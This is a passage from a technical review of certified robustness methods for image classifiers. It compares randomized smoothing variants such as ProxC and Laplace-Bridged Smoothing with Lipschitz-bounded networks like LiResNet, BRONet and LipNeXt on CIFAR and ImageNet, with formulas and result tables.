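The half-space formula again gives the limit, which ensures that even the worst attack can raise the rate only to α. The threshold is the lowest one that keeps (k + 1)/(n + 1) below this limit, where k is the number of uncertified images approved and n is the number of held-out images.

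The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at radius 0.14 and σ = 0.50. The fallback version runs the ordinary certificate whenever the test rejects an image.

| Method | Guarantee | Images approved | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | each image | 70.06% | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | on average | 56.11% | 51 |
| ProxC with fallback | on average | 72.35% | 829 |

The test takes one pass, and the other 50 determine the class by majority vote. ProxC alone therefore uses 39 times fewer passes than ordinary smoothing with 2,000 copies. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.29%, below the permitted 5%. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of held-out images, so the rate for a particular set can exceed the limit. In a test with a larger network at radius 0, the rate reached 5.79%.

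ProxC works best at small radii. At a radius of 0.25, it correctly certified 41.7% of images, compared with 53.6% for ordinary smoothing. At 0.5, the figures were 28.0% and 47.6%. At 0.75, ProxC certified none, while ordinary smoothing still certified 41.1%.

The decline follows from the formula. The permitted rate on unattacked images is 2.7% at radius 0.14, 0.41% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. Because the calculation always adds one false approval, a rate of 0.08% requires at least 1,200 held-out images, even if the test never approves an uncertified one. A radius of 3σ would require nearly 600,000. ProxC therefore has a sampling limit too, but it depends on the number of held-out images instead of noisy copies. A more computationally intensive version samples up to 20,000 noisy copies of each held-out image. With the larger network, it approved 38.9% of images at radius 0.75, compared with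 59.8% for the ordinary certificate.

### An attacker who picks the image

RRISE and ProxC give marginal guarantees, which limit the error rate averaged over images. Ordinary smoothing gives a pointwise guarantee, which holds for each image separately, up to sampling error. The difference matters when an attacker can choose the image.

ProxC protects against any small perturbation of a randomly drawn image, but not against a deliberate choice of image. Suppose that 4% of all images show a certain road sign. ProxC could falsely approve an attacked version of every one of them and still meet its 5% limit. An attacker who knew this would attack only pictures of that sign and would always succeed. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that the error rate can exceed α in rare classes.

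With ordinary smoothing, choosing the image does not help an attacker in this way. The procedure draws fresh noise for every query, so for any image it reports too large a radius with probability at most α. An attacker can submit thousands of images and wait for an unlucky draw, but can't find an image on which the procedure usually fails. RRISE's errors, however, are repeatable, because the surrogate always gives the same output for the same image.

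The 5% limit is also a share of all images, including those the test rejects, so if ProxC approves 56% of images, false approvals could make up 9% of the approved ones. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the method where a known error rate is acceptable, such as auditing large datasets, or to decide which images need a full certificate.

### Sampling from an approximate distribution

Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which Lin and colleagues published in April 2026, draws as many samples as ordinary smoothing but does not run the network on them:

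1. Run the network once on the clean image, and calculate how its internal features change with small changes to the input.
2. Assume that the features change in a straight line under noise. Gaussian noise in the image then gives approximately Gaussian class scores, with a mean and covariance that the method can calculate.
3. Replace the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. This replacement is the Laplace bridge.
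4. Draw 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often the candidate class has the highest probability.
5. Compute a Clopper–Pearson bound from this count and use it in the ordinary radius formula.

On ImageNet, this took 10.8 seconds per image instead of 123.5. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, one CIFAR-10 network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

The confidence bound covers only the sampling error in step 4. With high probability, the bound is below the candidate's share under the Dirichlet distribution, but that share can differ from p. Taking more samples would make the estimate of the share more precise without bringing the share closer to p. A valid certificate would also have to subtract a bound on the errors from steps 2 and 3.

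Lin and colleagues' main theorem, which concerns step 3, shows that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the distribution from the Gaussian scores when the covariance of the scores is small. The bound on the difference contains an unknown constant and is not used to calculate the radius. The theorem does not compare either distribution with the network's real outputs on noisy images.

The straight-line assumption in step 2 is reasonable when the noise is small, but the length of the noise is about σ√d. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, this is 194, half the distance between an all-black and an all-white image. At a fixed σ, the noise gets longer as images grow, so the assumption is less justified for large images.

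The experiments suggest the error is very large. The table shows the share of images certified with the correct class at radius 0 and σ = 0.50, for networks trained without noise.

| Dataset | Real noisy copies | Laplace-Bridged Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 85.4% |
| ImageNet | 0.4% | 67.0% |

With 100,000 real noisy copies, an image gets a certificate if slightly more than half of the copies fall in one class. The first column therefore shows that these networks rarely recognise images under this much noise, so p for the correct class is usually below 1/2. Yet Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reports a value above 1/2 for most images. These values cannot be lower bounds on p, so the radii computed from them are not certificates for the smoothed classifier. Classifying 100 real noisy copies of each image would reveal most of the false values.

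The method's own prediction, the class with the largest Dirichlet parameter, is not certified this way either. The radius formula requires p to be the average of one fixed function over the noise, but the straight-line approximation changes with the image. The formula therefore does not guarantee that a neighbouring image gets the same prediction.

### How far the savings go

If a valid method needed 100 times fewer copies for every certificate, 100,000 copies would certify as much as 10 million do now, and the largest certifiable radius would rise from 3.81σ to 4.83σ. For per-pixel attacks on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the largest certifiable change would rise from 1.25 brightness levels to 1.59.

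Even knowing p exactly would not remove the factor of 1/√d from that conversion. RRISE and ProxC cannot remove it either, because they approximate the ordinary certificate.

Reducing the number of copies helps most with certificates that use more information than p. The two-batch gradient estimate needs about 98,000 copies on ImageNet, so even a tenfold reduction would make it much more practical. Double sampling would need more than 10¹⁵ copies to reach the radius of order √d that its theorem guarantees, and would still need more than 10¹³ after a hundredfold reduction.

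## Do certificates that need no sampling scale better?

Zeng and colleagues limited how much an encoder could magnify a change in its input, but still sampled noise for the rest of the network. Applying this kind of limit, called a Lipschitz bound, to the whole network removes the need for sampling. The gap between the top two class scores then gives a certified Euclidean radius in one forward pass, with no failure probability.

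### From a score gap to a radius

Let F(x) be the list of class scores for an image x. Suppose that for every pair of images

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L‖x − x′‖₂,

and let M be the gap between the highest score at x and the second highest. The radius follows in three steps:

1. A perturbation of length t changes the list of scores by a vector of length at most Lt.
2. To create a tie, this vector must close the gap M. The shortest one that does so lowers the top score by M/2 and raises the runner-up by M/2, which gives it a length of √(M²/4 + M²/4) = M/√2.
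3. A tie is therefore impossible while Lt is below M/√2.

The certified radius is

R = M/(√2 L).

With L = 1, a radius of 1 requires a gap of 1.41. The formula contains neither the dimension d nor a sample count.

The gap is useful only if L is known and small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks near the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network has a gap of 10.2, but it falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a Lipschitz-bounded network certifies a radius of 0.24.

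Smoothing imposes a Lipschitz bound too. As Brau and colleagues explain, Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Since it equals zero at p = 1/2, the predicted class cannot change within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p), the usual certified radius. Smoothing can impose this bound on any base classifier but requires estimating p from samples, whereas a Lipschitz network has the bound built into its layers and its scores can be computed without sampling.

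In principle, the Lipschitz certificate can be perfect. With two classes, a network could output the distance from the image to the nearest change of class, positive for one class and negative for the other. This output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so the certified radius equals the true distance. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that certain Lipschitz-bounded networks with a single output can approximate any such function. The difficulty is finding and training a good enough network.

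### What has to scale instead

Designers bound each layer of a network separately and multiply the bounds. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the smallest valid bound is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

Small errors in these bounds multiply with depth. Modern image networks use residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If g has a bound of 1, the usual bound for the block is 1 + 1 = 2. This is exact only if the correction points in the same direction as the input, but in high dimensions two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular. If they were exactly perpendicular and equally long, the block would stretch its input by only √2. Over 12 such blocks, the usual bound would be 2¹² = 4,096 while the actual stretch would be (√2)¹² = 64, so the certified radius would be 64 times too small.

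*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem with LiResNet, a network whose corrections are linear. The input and the correction then combine into one matrix, which has a much tighter bound. Attention, the main component of transformers, is harder to include because its output can change at an unlimited rate. Lipschitz versions of attention exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

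Adding layers also brings less benefit than in ordinary networks. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, report diminishing returns from adding blocks to LiResNet beyond about a dozen, and that LiResNet could not fully fit the CIFAR-10 training images. They suggest that slack in the layer bounds accumulates and restricts deep networks too much.

Certificates that need no sampling can still depend on dimension through the size of the network. The LiResNet paper cites a 2021 result by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke that a smooth decision boundary can require d times as many parameters as an unrestricted one. Memory is a more immediate problem, since several earlier designs do not easily fit into it at 224 by 224 pixels. LiResNet's first layer therefore cuts an ImageNet image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, and later layers work on a grid of that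 size. Each patch has 588 values and the ImageNet network has 588 channels, so this step need not discard any information.

Having more classes makes training harder. The standard training loss pushed away only the nearest competing class. With 200 classes, that competitor changed from one pass through the data to the next for more than 30% of images early in training, compared with about 10% for CIFAR-10's ten classes. LiResNet's loss pushes away all the other classes at once, which helped but did not remove the problem. When Hu and colleagues went from 100 ImageNet classes to all 1,000, the accuracy of an ordinary network fell by 10%, while both the ordinary and the certified accuracy of networks trained for a radius of 1 fell by 30%.

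### Progress on ImageNet

In 2023, LiResNet gave the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet, with 35.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. It ran certification on all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, raised this to 37.6% with BRONet. Its layers are exactly orthogonal, so they preserve distances. A Lipschitz network cannot give every image a large gap, so BRONet's loss puts less weight on images that already have one. This loss accounted for more than half of the gain over LiResNet. Adding 2 million synthetic training images raised the result to 40.7%.

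LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, has up to 2 billion parameters. Each of its 32 blocks works as follows:

1. Add a learned value for each position in the grid.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shift some of them by one position in each of the four directions, and undo the mixing.
3. Mix the channels with a second orthogonal matrix and add a constant to each.
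4. Replace three quarters of the channels with their absolute values and leave the rest unchanged.

None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs, so L = 1 for the whole stack. The shifts replace convolutions, which normally combine neighbouring positions. Hu and colleagues state that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. (The printed proof has a gap, and the statement can fail for filters as large as the image, but it holds for filters up to about half the image's width.)

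Earlier designs recomputed an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters at every training step. LipNeXt instead rotates each matrix slightly and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data. This adds at most about five matrix multiplications per update.

The table shows accuracy (%) on ImageNet. LipNeXt was trained separately for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Accuracy / certified at 0.14 | Accuracy / certified at 1.0 |
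|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 2023 | 86 million | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet, 2025 | 86 million | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | not reported |
| BRONet, 2025 | 86 million | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | not reported |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 1 billion | no | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 2 billion | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At radius 0.14, the largest LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a percentage point higher than that of a BRONet that has one twenty-third as many parameters and was trained with some synthetic data. LipNeXt's lead in ordinary accuracy is larger.

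Certified accuracy does improve with model size. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, it rose from 22.9% to 30.0% when LipNeXt was made four times wider, which multiplies the parameters by about 16. That is about 1.8 points per doubling of the parameters. Depth helped less, with no gain from 64 to 128 blocks. On all 1,000 classes, going from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at radius 0.14.

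Brau and colleagues' October 2026 survey of the field still lists LipNeXt among the newest designs. A month later, Zargarbashi and colleagues used LiResNet's 35.0% as their deterministic comparison, although LipNeXt had already exceeded that figure.

### Smoothing at the same radii

The next table compares these networks with smoothing results collected in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022). The last column is that paper's own system, a diffusion denoiser with the BEiT classifier. Certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so the smoothing accuracies at radius 0.5 are lower bounds on those at 0.14.

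| Radius on ImageNet | LiResNet | LipNeXt | Smoothing, no extra data | Smoothing, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 35.0% | 41.2% | at least 57.0% | at least 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 14.2% | 22.4% | 44.6% | 54.3% |

Smoothing leads at both radii, even without extra data. At radius 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 56.1% with Cohen and colleagues' 2019 ResNet-50 and only 2,000 noisy copies. Smoothing without extra data also reaches 30.4% at radius 2.0 and 23.4% at radius 3.0, and both radii are much larger than those in the Lipschitz papers.

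The number of parameters does not explain the difference, since the denoiser and BEiT together have 857 million, less than half as many as the largest LipNeXt. But smoothing can use any existing network, including one trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. A Lipschitz network needs its own architecture and training, and Hu and colleagues leave training on large collections of images and text to future work.

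Smoothing still has higher certified accuracy than methods that need no sampling, as it did in 2023. LipNeXt came closer to the 2022 smoothing results than LiResNet had, by 6 percentage points at radius 0.14 and 8 at radius 1. But smoothing has improved too. Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 64% at radius 1, measured on 100 images, which is 42 points above LipNeXt. The gap between the 2022 system and LiResNet was 40 points. If each doubling of LipNeXt's size kept adding 1.3 points at radius 1, matching even the 2022 system would take about 25 doublings, so most of the improvement would have to come from more data or a better design.

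Hu and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the gap is a fundamental limit of deterministic certificates. Lipschitz networks have clear advantages when computation is limited or an application allows no failure probability. They compute the certified scores directly, so an attacker cannot exploit sampling error by making the vote close.

### More pixels or more classes?

Results on smaller images suggest that certified accuracy depends more on the number of classes than on the number of pixels. The table gives LipNeXt's certified accuracy at radius 0.14 when trained without synthetic data.

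| Dataset | d | Classes | Parameters | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 256 million | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 100 | 256 million | 44.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 12,288 | 200 | 256 million | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1,000 | 2 billion | 41.2% |

Certified accuracy is 29 points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although d is the same. It is higher on ImageNet than on TinyImageNet, even though ImageNet has 12 times as many values per image and five times as many classes. However, ImageNet also has more training images and a larger network.

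However, a fixed Euclidean radius gives less protection on a larger image, and the ImageNet radius that matches 0.14 on CIFAR-10 is about 1. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 22.4% at that radius on ImageNet, compared with 73.2% at 0.14 on CIFAR-10. So Lipschitz networks have not overcome this disadvantage of large images either.

### How certain is a deterministic certificate?

The theorem has no failure probability, but a program can still compute L incorrectly. LiResNet uses the power method to estimate how much a matrix stretches vectors. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe flaws that another group found in the software for an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but attacks found more adversarial examples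 within that radius than the certificates allowed.

LipNeXt's Lipschitz bound assumes that its matrices are orthogonal, but training in low-precision arithmetic can leave them slightly off. If each of the 96 matrix factors in its 32 blocks stretched vectors by 0.1% more than assumed, the correct bound could be 10% higher and the certified radius 10% too large. This error is not statistical, so more noisy samples would not reduce it. A careful implementation can avoid it by computing an upper bound for each finished matrix and allowing for rounding.

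### The maximum norm

Certificates that need no sampling still have the factor of √d for per-pixel attacks. Their Euclidean radius converts to a per-pixel radius in the same way as for smoothing, which gives M/(√2 L√d). On ImageNet, LipNeXt's Euclidean radius of 1 covers a change of only 0.66 brightness levels per value, and its radius of 0.14 covers 0.09 levels.

A Euclidean Lipschitz bound cannot rule out the brightness detector either. A network that outputs the sum of all d values divided by √d has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but raising every value by r changes its output by r√d.

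Bounding the network directly in the maximum norm avoids the conversion. If changing every value by at most r changes each score by at most Lr, the gap M shrinks by at most 2Lr, so the certified radius is M/(2L). For a matrix layer, L is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row.

The benefit depends on what the network has learned. If its answer depends on a single pixel whose value is R from the cut-off, the direct bound gives the correct per-pixel radius, R, but converting the Euclidean radius gives only R/388 on ImageNet. For the brightness detector, both calculations give the same small radius because that classifier really is vulnerable.

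A maximum-norm bound also restricts the weights more than a Euclidean bound does. A unit that weights all d inputs equally can give each a weight of at most 1/d, instead of 1/√d. Its response to a pattern spread over the whole image is therefore √d times weaker, which makes a large score gap harder to obtain.

SortNet, for example, has a direct maximum-norm bound. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses it as a baseline, but describes Euclidean smoothing certificates as capable of state-of-the-art results when converted to the maximum norm. LiResNet, BRONet and LipNeXt use Euclidean bounds, so their ImageNet results do not show whether maximum-norm networks can work at that scale.
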